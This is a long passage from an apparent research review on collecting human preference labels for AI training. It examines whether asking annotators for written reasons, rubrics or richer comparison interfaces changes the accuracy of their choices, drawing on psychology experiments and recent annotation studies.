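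Many preferences have no expert answer to check against. Schaekermann et al. (2018) note that earlier studies of workers exchanging arguments mostly assumed that every disagreement has a correct resolution. That is reasonable when the question is whether a sentence shows that someone lived in Botswana, but not when Ana likes short answers and Ben likes detailed ones. Asking both for reasons might make them agree more often because they read more carefully, or because they both start choosing whatever is easiest to justify, which would distort their preferences. A developer can't tell from higher agreement which has happened. In the web page study, agreement and accuracy rose together, but the researchers could measure accuracy only because they had expert judgments.

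An overlap filter is especially risky for matters of taste. If three annotators mark the same passage about tone and two mark different passages about accuracy, the filter will discard the two. Those two may be wrong if the question is factual, but if it is about preference, they may represent users who care about something else.

Annotators can also now use a chatbot to pick out passages from a page, which workers could not do when McDonnell and colleagues ran their experiment. An annotator can choose a rating at random, paste in the page, and ask for three sentences that support the rating. The sentences will be genuine and will pass an automatic check, but the annotator will have made almost no effort to find them. An excerpt is therefore weaker evidence of careful reading than it was in 2016, and the 15-point improvement may be smaller among people who use these tools.

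## Can giving reasons distort a preference?

A program can check that an excerpt comes from an answer, but not that the excerpt is why the annotator chose that answer. Ana might prefer an answer because it sounds kind, then justify her choice by pointing to its three examples. The developer would then get a true label with a misleading reason. It would be worse if Ana looked for a reason before choosing, noticed that the other answer had five examples, and picked that one instead. She could also read a reason written by a colleague or a chatbot and be persuaded by it.

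### Reasons that did not cause the choice

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and people instead cited differences they thought they had noticed in the stockings.

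In a later experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed, confident reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. It is weaker for moral and political opinions, where people noticed between a third and a half of the reversed answers.

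Wu tried the same trick on preference annotators. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After ten of the choices, Wu showed them a single answer on a new page, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked why. In four of the ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One person had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When Wu showed them the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

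The 9% detection rate probably understates how many swaps people noticed, because a swap counted as detected only if the written reason explicitly mentioned it. Eleven people did this at least once, and nine others described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so 20 of the 50 were at least partly aware of them. The form rejected very short text, so anyone who suspected a glitch still had to write something to continue. Many of the pairs may also have been too close for people to care which answer they had picked, since the annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

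Wu swapped the answers after annotators had clicked on their choice. Ordinary annotation software doesn't do this, so the recorded choices would still be right, although Wu describes undetected swaps as corrupting the training signal. The experiment casts more doubt on the written reasons, because it shows that people can write a specific, fluent reason for preferring an answer they rejected. In Wu's data, these reasons matched genuine ones in length and timing, so a developer could not have used either to filter them out.

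People can describe their choices much better under other conditions. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for a home. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices guessed the weights less accurately than the participant reported them, so participants weren't simply working out the weights from their own behaviour.

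Morris and colleagues gave people the list of attributes, while an annotator comparing two answers has to identify them herself. Their participants also described a habit over 100 choices, which is easier than explaining a single choice. So a developer who wants to know what annotators care about might do better to show them a fixed list of criteria at the end of a session and ask how much each one mattered. Ana could probably report that she usually favours short answers, even if her reason for a particular choice is unreliable.

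### When looking for a reason changes the choice

Wilson went on to test whether reasons can alter the preferences they are supposed to explain. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams that experts had already rated. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, there were five jams, and half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The students' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.11 in the group that gave reasons for the jams and at 0.55 in the other group.

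In a second experiment, 243 students chose courses. Some analysed their reasons, some evaluated every attribute of every course, and the rest did neither. The third group's choices agreed most with expert opinion, measured by ratings from students who had taken the courses. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while evaluating everything makes the options look more alike. Forms with many criteria could have the same effect on annotators.

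Expert opinion is an odd standard for taste, since someone who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore checked whether people were happy with their own choices. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters, including a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones. About half wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and took one home.

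Of the 21 women who had not written about the posters, 20 chose the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. When the researchers phoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

Wilson and colleagues think this happened because people notice the features that are easiest to put into words. Writing that a cat poster is funny is easier than explaining why a Monet is appealing. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and then adopted the opinion their reasons implied. The correlation between that implied opinion and their later ratings was 0.93. After a few weeks the reasons had faded, and presumably their usual taste returned.

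Knowledge seemed to protect people. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 9 for the women who gave details of their art education.

| Art courses taken | Posters | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Art | 7.39 | 5.56 |
| Fewer | Humorous | 3.63 | 6.08 |
| More | Art | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| More | Humorous | 4.17 | 4.97 |

The less experienced group went from strongly preferring the art to slightly preferring the jokes. But the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.10), and knowledge made no clear difference to which poster people took home.

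The MIT Press Reader raises two objections to the jam experiment. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so their memories may have blurred. They may also have made their ratings match their reasons to look consistent. The poster experiment avoids most of these problems. The posters were in the room while people wrote, the experimenter threw the written reasons away before the ratings, and nobody watched the women choose.

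The poster results don't entirely fit the theory. If regret comes from a temporary change of taste, women who gave reasons and still chose art should have been as happy with it as women who chose art without giving reasons. On a scale where the average is about zero, their satisfaction was −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the other group. The groups were small, so this may be chance, but the same is true of the main findings. There don't appear to be any large direct replications of the jam or poster experiments. An experiment with almost 400 people did not support a bolder claim from the same area of research, that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought.

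### Tone against countable facts

Suppose a user's father has just learned that he has dementia, and the user asks how to tell the children. Answer A is gentle and makes two suggestions. Answer B briskly lists seven. Ana prefers A at first, but she finds it hard to say what makes it gentle, and she can easily point out that B makes more suggestions. If she has to write a reason before she chooses, she may talk herself into B.

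A simple model shows when this would matter. Let *w* be the weight Ana gives to tone, with the rest going to content:

$$\text{preference for A} = w \times \text{A's lead on tone} - (1 - w) \times \text{B's lead on content}$$

If A leads by 3 on tone and B leads by 4 on content, weights of 0.6 on tone and 0.4 on content give 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, and Ana chooses A. If looking for a reason shifts both weights to 0.5, the result is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, and she chooses B. If B led by only 1 on content, she would choose A with either set of weights. So a modest shift in attention changes only close choices. If many annotators shift in the same direction, the reward model will learn to favour long lists.

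Annotators do mention length when they explain their preferences. Wang and colleagues found words associated with correctness in 49% of the reasons collected for HelpSteer3-Preference, and words associated with verbosity in 31%. These figures show what annotators mentioned, which may differ from what influenced their choices. They also depend on how the reasons were collected, since those in the researchers' previous dataset were more than twice as long and mentioned every quality more often.

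Looking for a reason should help in the carpet comparison, because the bleach is easy to describe and a good reason to reject the answer. Wilson and colleagues make a similar point about can openers, which people like for a few obvious reasons that are probably the real ones. Developers could make tone easier to describe by giving annotators words for it, such as "patronising" or "abrupt", with examples of each. That might offer some of the protection that art courses seemed to give, although the poster experiment didn't test training.

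### When having to justify a judgment helps

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to someone else. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* summarises 266 experiments on it. Much of this research builds on *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), in which Lerner and Tetlock asked when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse.

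Philip Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they can save effort by agreeing instead of anticipating objections. They also need to be free of pressure to defend what they have already said or done, because people who have committed to an answer tend to look for ways to justify it.

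Annotators often know the audience's views, because they have read the developer's guidelines and seen which of their judgments reviewers send back. If Ana's reviewer likes thorough answers, she can avoid trouble by preferring them too. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff, found that accountability can lead people to emphasise information acceptable to those they answer to, rather than the most accurate information. Reviewers who check the reasons for choices that are a matter of taste should therefore look for care and specificity, and keep their own preference to themselves.

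The benefits also depend on the task. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountable people paid more attention to evidence against their views, and others in which weak clues distracted them more easily. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that explicit reasoning made people worse at an intuitive task and better at an analytic one. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that making people answer for how they made a judgment, rather than for its result, improved judgment when each clue contributed separately, but not when the clues had to be read in combination. Counting factual errors is like the first kind of task, while judging tone is more like the second,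 since a joke can be charming in one answer and callous in another.

The closest test of asking people to explain randomly selected choices after making them found neither benefit nor harm. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), 144 people estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from features such as leg length. Each person made 250 estimates and saw the right answer after each one. One group had to explain 20 of these, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce the estimate. On new bugs, that group's typical error was 6.2 points, compared with 5.5 for people who explained nothing, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. In a second experiment with a simpler rule, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. People were less confident about the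 estimates they had to explain, but no more accurate.

This result suggests that explaining does little harm but also brings little benefit, even though everyone in the explaining group knew in advance that they might be asked for reasons. However, participants learned from 250 correct answers, which may have masked any effect of explaining, and preference annotators rarely get correct answers to learn from.

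### Reasons that a machine wrote

Some developers may want to save annotators time by showing them reasons written by a language model. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how such reasons affect judgments of common sense. They took 100 questions from two benchmarks, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, and used the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People read one or both arguments, then rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows how the average of their 3,000 ratings differed from earlier ratings made without arguments.

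| Questions | Answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Correct | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Social | Wrong | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| General | Correct | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| General | Wrong | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Oddly, correct answers scored lower for plausibility with an argument for them than they had in a previous study. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is "plausible", readers start to wonder whether it is obvious. Alternatively, the two sets of ratings may not be perfectly comparable. Comparing only the new ratings avoids that problem, and the arguments still had a large effect. The same answers scored between 0.6 and 1.1 points higher with an argument for them than with an argument against.

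Showing a favourable argument for each answer doesn't cancel out the arguments' influence. Without arguments, correct answers scored 1.76 points higher than wrong ones on the social questions and 1.94 points higher on the general ones. When every answer came with an argument in its favour, the gaps shrank to 1.03 and 1.05. People rated one answer at a time, so side-by-side comparisons might give different results, but an annotator who reads a polished argument for each answer may well judge the two to be closer in quality than they are.

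Suggested labels can influence annotators just as much when no argument accompanies them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 annotators to mark the themes in quotations from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccines in New York. Five people judged each quotation. Without suggestions, a majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how they were presented. In one version, the theme of basing decisions on data was marked in 19 of the 200 quotations, up from 4.

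GPT-4's suggested labels didn't save annotators time, though annotators who saw them also had to rate how helpful they were. The suggestions did make annotators more confident. They also raised GPT-4's score on a 0-to-1 measure of labelling accuracy, from 0.47 against unaided annotators to 0.79 against those who had seen its labels. Some of the new labels may have been correct ones that unaided annotators had missed, and we can't be sure on such a subjective task. But the rise in agreement is not independent evidence for the model. Annotators should not see machine-written reasons, including any draft explanation in the text box, until they have chosen.

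### Should the choice come first?

Giving reasons is most likely to distort close comparisons in which a quality that is hard to describe, such as warmth or humour, competes with something an annotator can count. The distortion is probably greater when annotators know little about the kind of writing they are judging. Errors on close pairs may also do more damage in training. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a training set and compared the resulting reward models with one trained on the original labels. The smaller of Wu's two models ranked 40% of test pairs differently when the reversed labels were on the closest pairs, compared with 23% when they were on the clearest pairs. However, Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, and writing reasons would change far fewer.

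Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose. That seems right for factual comparisons, where looking for evidence may expose a mistake, as the accuracy gains from excerpts suggest. For matters of taste, the jam, course and poster experiments suggest the opposite order, so the software should record the choice before asking for a reason.

Locking the choice before asking for a reason doesn't fully prevent distortion. Annotators who know they will be asked may start composing a reason while they read, which is another argument for asking only occasionally. Giving a reason can also affect later comparisons. Wu cites experiments in which people went on to prefer the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen. If Ana writes "A is shorter" because she can't think of anything better, she may start to favour short answers.

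A strict lock would also stop Ana from correcting herself if she discovers the bleach while writing. The software can instead save her first choice, ask for the reason, and then let her enter a second choice separately. On comparisons with known answers, the developer can count how many changes correct a mistake and how many introduce one. If 1,000 comparisons produce 60 corrections and 15 new mistakes, writing reasons has raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and the second choice is the better label for that kind of material. Some annotators will defend a mistake they have already recorded, so the benefit of looking for reasons could be larger than this measure shows.

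Matters of taste have no known answers, but a developer can ask annotators again later, as the poster researchers did by phone. Annotators would write a reason before judging some pairs, chosen at random, and judge the rest without giving one. A few weeks later they would judge all the pairs again without giving reasons. If the choices made after writing a reason match the later choices less often than those made without one, the reasons probably changed people's preferences only temporarily, and the developer should train on choices made before any reason is given.

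## How do richer interfaces compare with plain comparisons when people judge AI outputs?

A few recent studies have tested richer interfaces on people judging AI outputs, which is closer to annotation than tasting jam or choosing posters. Some interfaces give annotators more to do, while others help them read. Scoring both carpet answers on ten criteria would be extra work for Ana. A screen that lines up the two answers and shows that only B mentions bleach would save her some reading, and she could still finish with a single click.

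### Scoring against a rubric

*JudgmentBench* reports the main test of a more demanding form. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement or preparing questions for a first client meeting.

The researchers needed a right answer that didn't depend on either method, so they built differences in quality into the outputs. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. For one task, a lawyer compared three outputs, one at each level, in pairs with no ties allowed. For the next, the same lawyer scored three outputs one at a time against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

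| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which a single lawyer put the better output ahead, where "better" means the one the researchers intended to be better. Guessing gives 0.5. With rubrics, the output with the higher total wins, and a tie counts as half a win. If a lawyer gives the excellent output 14 points and the other two 11 each, the excellent output wins both of its pairs and the third pair is a tie, so the win rate is 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83.

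The rank correlation pools everyone's judgments of a task before checking the order. For rubrics, the researchers averaged the scores at each level. For comparisons, they fitted the Bradley-Terry model, which turns choices into scores. They then ranked the three levels and compared that ranking with the intended one. With three levels and no ties, Spearman's formula for rank correlation reduces to:

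$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{4}$$

Here *d* is the difference between a level's intended rank and its observed rank. The correct order gives a correlation of 1. Swapping "excellent" and "good" gives differences of 1, 1 and 0, so the correlation is 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1. Random orders average 0, not far below the rubrics' result.

The large gap in rank correlation is mostly the gap in win rate, magnified by pooling. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If 17 independent judgments are each right 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, but if they are each right 54% of the time, that falls to about 64%. The win rate, where comparisons led by 13 percentage points, is therefore more relevant to a developer who buys one judgment per pair.

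The difference in time is easier to interpret because a lawyer made three judgments of three outputs under either method. Comparisons took about 40% as long as the other method.

### Were the lawyers choosing the longer output?

Claude wrote more when the researchers asked for better work. Excellent outputs were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and the longer output was the intended winner in 99.3% of comparisons. Someone who always picked the longer output would have chosen the intended winner much more often than the lawyers did.

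The lawyers picked the longer output only about two-thirds of the time, so they didn't follow that rule mechanically. But they probably skimmed. The two outputs in a typical pair differed by about 595 words, and a person reading 250 words a minute can read only 480 words in 1.92 minutes, which is less than that difference. Each output appeared in two pairs, so the lawyers could reuse some of their reading, but few can have read everything closely.

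To test how much length mattered, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers. They kept each excellent output and had Claude write a longer version of the weaker one, reversing the length gap. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. Across 300 comparisons, the share won by the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers now preferred the supposedly worse output most of the time.

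The researchers split the original advantage into a part due to length, *L*, and a part due to everything else, *Q*:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. With outputs of equal length, the excellent one would have won about 57% of the time, close to the 54% that rubrics achieved in the main experiment.

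The comparison with rubrics is rough because the 300 pairs were not a random sample and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the new lengths. The estimate is also imprecise, as length could leave anywhere from 6% to 57% of the advantage unexplained. Some of the preference for length may be justified, since a longer legal memo can cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out. But a reward model trained on these comparisons would have learned to favour long answers even when the extra words weren't useful.

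### Why the rubrics did badly

Outputs at different quality levels received the same points on a given criterion in about three-quarters of comparisons. For example, two outputs that mention a filing deadline both get the point, even if only one explains what happens when the client misses it. Excellent outputs got more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of these comparisons and fewer in 10.5%, so the scores differed very little between the two levels.

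The rubrics also concentrated on completeness. The researchers checked 84 criteria from five rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities they had varied, mostly completeness. Lawyers who admired an output's reasoning often had no criterion for rewarding it.

Eight language models also did both tasks, and all eight did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win rate of 0.890 with comparisons and 0.465 with rubrics. Some rubrics had more than 20 criteria, which people might find tedious, but models don't get bored. Their results therefore suggest that much of the problem was in the rubrics themselves, although the models may also have been using length as a cue. Better criteria might have produced a different result.

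The intended order is also questionable. An AI model told to show "intermediate" nuance may not produce worse work, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one in only 69 of 100 test pairs. With comparisons, the seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience had a win rate of 0.557, while those with four to seven years had 0.743. The more experienced lawyers may have read less carefully, or they may have been harder to impress with a long memo, in which case better judges get lower win rates.

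All six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas a real output might be thorough but unclear. Criteria seem most likely to help with such mixed outputs, because they keep a strength in one quality from hiding a weakness in another. GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons when the researchers mixed high and low levels of the qualities, but they did not test this with lawyers.

None of this tests written explanations. Ticking off whether a memo mentions a deadline is a different task from explaining why one memo is better than another, and comments were optional under both methods. Each lawyer also used only one method on any task, so we can't tell whether filling in a rubric first would improve the comparison, which was the idea behind WebGPT's long form. The experiment gives developers a reason not to replace comparisons with detailed scoring, at least with rubrics like these, but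 it is much weaker evidence about adding a written sentence to a comparison.

### When ratings and choices disagree

Scores and comparisons produced different results in earlier work. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 Mechanical Turk workers rate individual AI answers from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the same answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments for each item, then checked 500 pairs to see whether the ratings and choices agreed.

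| Ratings and choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| Ratings equal, but choosers had a favourite | 27.5% |
| Ratings different, but choosers called it equal | 17.5% |
| Opposite favourites | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two methods disagreed on about 60% of pairs. That figure is correct but sounds worse than it is, because in most of the disagreements one method produced a tie and the other a favourite. When both methods produced a favourite, it was the same one 66% of the time.

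People don't match their own earlier choices much better than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first said "much better" and 59% when they had said "slightly better". The two studies used different answers and different people, and combining three judgments should remove some inconsistency. Even so, ordinary inconsistency, rather than the form, could explain many of the opposite favourites.

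The form of feedback probably has some effect on people's judgments. Bansal and colleagues asked for explanations in a few cases where ratings and choices disagreed. In one, people choosing between answers preferred a dense answer because the other seemed dull, while people giving ratings marked the dense one down for being dense and not following the instructions. In other cases, raters rewarded density while choosers cared more about accuracy. These explanations are best treated as ideas to test, because they came from a handful of examples and people's stated reasons can be unreliable.

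Whether people compared or rated answers also affected which AI system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, using feedback from GPT-3.5, and had each pick the best of 64 answers from a chatbot. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained system improved the chatbot's win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the rating-trained one improved it by 5.3. When people rated answers, the comparison-trained system's gain was 4.3 points and the rating-trained one's was 5.0. A developer who switches from comparisons to ratings halfway through a project could therefore think the model had changed when only the feedback format had.

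### Helping the annotator read

Shi and colleagues built DxHF to make comparisons easier without asking for extra feedback. The software uses GPT-4 to break each answer into short claims with one piece of information each. It shows the claims beside the original text, fades those that have little to do with the question, and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. In the carpet comparison, a line would probably connect the advice to blot the stain in both answers, while "apply bleach" would have no line, so Ana would be less likely to miss it.

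The researchers tested DxHF with 160 people recruited through Prolific. Each person made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary screen, in varying order. They picked the right answer 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.029), but took an average of 18 seconds longer per comparison when using DxHF. Some of the extra time may have been spent learning the software, since nobody used it for more than five real comparisons.

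The improvement was larger, at 6.4 points, among the 138 people who did not give the highest confidence rating. This fits the idea that help with reading matters most when people are unsure. But participants rated their confidence after using each interface, and several said DxHF made them more confident. If it did, the interface affected who counted as unsure, which makes the larger gain less trustworthy than the overall one.

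The researchers excluded pairs that differed by more than 30 words, so the gain did not come from steering people towards long answers, the problem that complicates the legal experiment. They also removed short answers and questions that needed specialist knowledge. These exclusions left only ten pairs. Participants made 800 judgments with each interface and got about 38 more right with DxHF, but all the judgments were about those ten pairs. The overall gain would have been the same if DxHF had raised accuracy by 47 points on one pair and had no effect on the other nine.

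A more basic problem is what counted as right. The researchers used the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had compared chatbot answers for the AI company Anthropic. A participant was "accurate" if she agreed with those earlier workers, who had also been reading two blocks of text on an ordinary screen. If a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, and the interface has the same effect on those pairs as on the others, then:

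$$\text{measured gain} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true gain}$$

If 20% of the labels were randomly wrong, a measured gain of 4.7 points would mean a true gain of 7.8, so random mistakes make DxHF look less useful than it is. Mistakes that the earlier workers shared could make it look more useful than it is. If those workers tended to choose whichever answer had more points obviously related to the question, software that highlights such points would lead people to the same choices, and the researchers would count those choices as accurate. Expert labels, or answers with deliberately planted errors, would give a clearer result.

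A smaller experiment tested which features helped. Thirty-six people each made three comparisons with the full version, three with the lines removed and three with the fading removed. They were right in 72, 71 and 68 of the 108 judgments per version (66.7%, 65.7% and 63.0%), so the differences mean very little. Participants rated the full version most useful, though.

A language model determines which claims DxHF fades, so its mistakes could lead many annotators to overlook the same thing. One participant also warned that people might study the claims without reading the answer as a whole. Shi and colleagues accept that the design is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. A list of separate facts may also shift annotators' focus from warmth towards countable details, as written reasons can.

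Many participants liked DxHF for complicated questions and found the ordinary screen quicker for simple ones. Shi and colleagues designed the tool to open from a button beside the normal comparison, which seems to suit long factual answers. Its benefit would be harder to measure if it were optional, though, because the people who choose to use it may already be more careful.

### How hard the work feels

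Researchers often measure strain with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration (*Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, 2025). In the original version, each person weights the six scales by how much each one matters to the task. Many researchers skip that step and use the plain average, known as the raw score.

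Suppose Ana uses scales from 0 to 10 and gives 7 for mental demand, 1 for physical demand, 4 for time pressure, 6 for effort, 3 for how badly she thinks she did and 3 for frustration. Her raw score is the average, 4.0. If a new text box raised her mental demand from 7 to 10 and changed nothing else, her score would rise only to 4.5, so a developer should look at the separate scales as well as the average. Some researchers think one question about overall workload is nearly as informative, and annotators could easily answer it after every session.

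Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, used the questionnaire to compare their correction software with ordinary editing and ranking. In their software, an annotator clicks on the first wrong token (a word or part of a word) in a model's answer and either picks a replacement from the model's own alternatives or types one. The model then rewrites everything after that point. Three annotators used all three methods on descriptions of images, with 21 prompts for each method.

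| Method | Median time | Mean time | Workload (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one token, then let the model continue | 330 seconds | 516 seconds | 3.1 |
| Edit the whole answer by hand | 681 seconds | 711 seconds | 6.8 |
| Rank four answers | 336 seconds | 684 seconds | 5.4 |

These annotators found correcting an answer easier than ranking several, even though it sounds like more work. One said that ranking meant holding a very long context in mind. Correcting gave them something to do as they read, and they did not have to remember four answers. Ranking also produced an acceptable answer for only 11 of the 21 prompts, because sometimes all four answers were poor.

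Three people's ratings are weak evidence, particularly when the raters can tell which tool is new. Yang and colleagues also used a different platform for each method, so they can't separate the effect of the method from that of the software. And ranking four long answers takes more effort than comparing two, so the result doesn't show that corrections are easier than an ordinary pairwise comparison. It does suggest that how much annotators have to remember can matter as much as how much they have to write.

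Free comments were also less tiring than comparisons in a study of assistive robots. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) showed ten adults with paralysis videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal. Participants used three methods, in varying order, to tell the researchers how they wanted the robot to behave. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and spoken or typed comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The full set of pairwise comparisons would have had 153 items, and participants had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes.

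Comments scored better than comparisons on all six workload scales. They also scored better than the questionnaire on mental and physical demand, despite taking two minutes longer than it did. The gap between comments and comparisons is largely due to the number of comparisons. Each took about 44 seconds, so all 153 would have taken nearly two hours, which anyone would find more tiring than talking for six minutes. Physical effort also matters much more to people with paralysis than to most annotators.

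In this study the comments replaced the comparisons, so the result does not show how burdensome it is to explain each choice. Shankar and colleagues also did not test whether comments led to better robot behaviour than the other methods. But the study suggests that annotators could talk for a few minutes at the end of a session about what matters to them, instead of weighting a fixed list of criteria.

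A pilot can be enough to show that a form is too demanding. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked with community groups in Montreal to collect judgments of AI-generated images of streets, parks and squares. They had chosen six criteria, such as safety, comfort and accessibility, but people in the pilot found it difficult to judge every pair of images on all six and felt they were making little progress. The controls also took up so much of the screen that the images had to be small, which made details harder to see.

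The researchers cut the form from six criteria to three, chosen at random for each pair, and 18 annotators used it for the main project. They say this led to more meaningful engagement, but they did not measure accuracy or workload under the two designs. Each criterion now appears on only half the pairs, and any two appear together on only one pair in five, so it takes five times as many pairs to learn how, say, safety and comfort are related. The change still seems reasonable if annotators would otherwise have rushed through all six.

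Instructions can add to annotators' work before they start annotating. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people a rule for comparing behaviour and then asked them to apply it in an unfamiliar setting. Training on the more complicated of two rules did not shift people's preferences as intended. The researchers suspect that learning the rule and then the new setting had tired people. Answers to a follow-up survey supported this, but the researchers did not test fatigue separately. Developers who want better explanations should be wary of first giving annotators a long manual on how to write them.

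### Has anyone tested written reasons directly?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned annotators either to choose between AI outputs or to choose and write a reason in their own words. Chang and colleagues tried something similar with image labels and found no gain in accuracy, but labelling an image is a different task from choosing between two long answers.

Several studies have collected reasons without a comparison group. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had readers choose between passages by human and AI writers and required a written reason for each choice. Citing earlier work, the researchers expected the reasons to make the choices more reliable, but they couldn't test this with their own data because every reader had to write them.

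In *DesignPref* (2025), 13 designers explained which screen design they preferred in each of 106 pairs. The 1,378 explanations helped show what designers look for, and they mentioned clean, readable layouts most often. But the designers had made their choices in an earlier study and saw them again while writing, so writing the explanations could not have affected the choices.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers would have to pay annotators for their time whether or not the annotators had to explain their choices. They would also need many more pairs than the ten in the DxHF study, all with reliable right answers. The better answer should be the shorter one in half of the pairs, so that annotators who simply prefer longer answers don't appear accurate. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 62% to 67%, about the size of the DxHF gain, would take roughly 1,400 independent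 judgments in each group. At five minutes per judgment, the two groups would need about 230 hours in total, slightly less than the lawyers spent on the rubric experiment.

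## Does a written explanation show that the annotator was paying attention?

Even if writing reasons doesn't improve annotators' choices, developers may want the reasons as evidence that annotators read the answers. Survey researchers had this idea first, because someone can get through an online questionnaire by clicking at random, and the clicks look much like everyone else's. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues explained in *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that random clicking doesn't produce sentences, so researchers used to guard against it by asking people to write a few, often to justify a previous answer.

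A written reason is stronger evidence of attention when it would be harder to write without reading the answers. "B tells the user to put bleach on wool" is good evidence that Ana read as far as step five of answer B, although she may not have read A at all. A stock phrase such as "A is clearer and more helpful" is almost no evidence that an annotator read either answer.

### How annotators fake a reason

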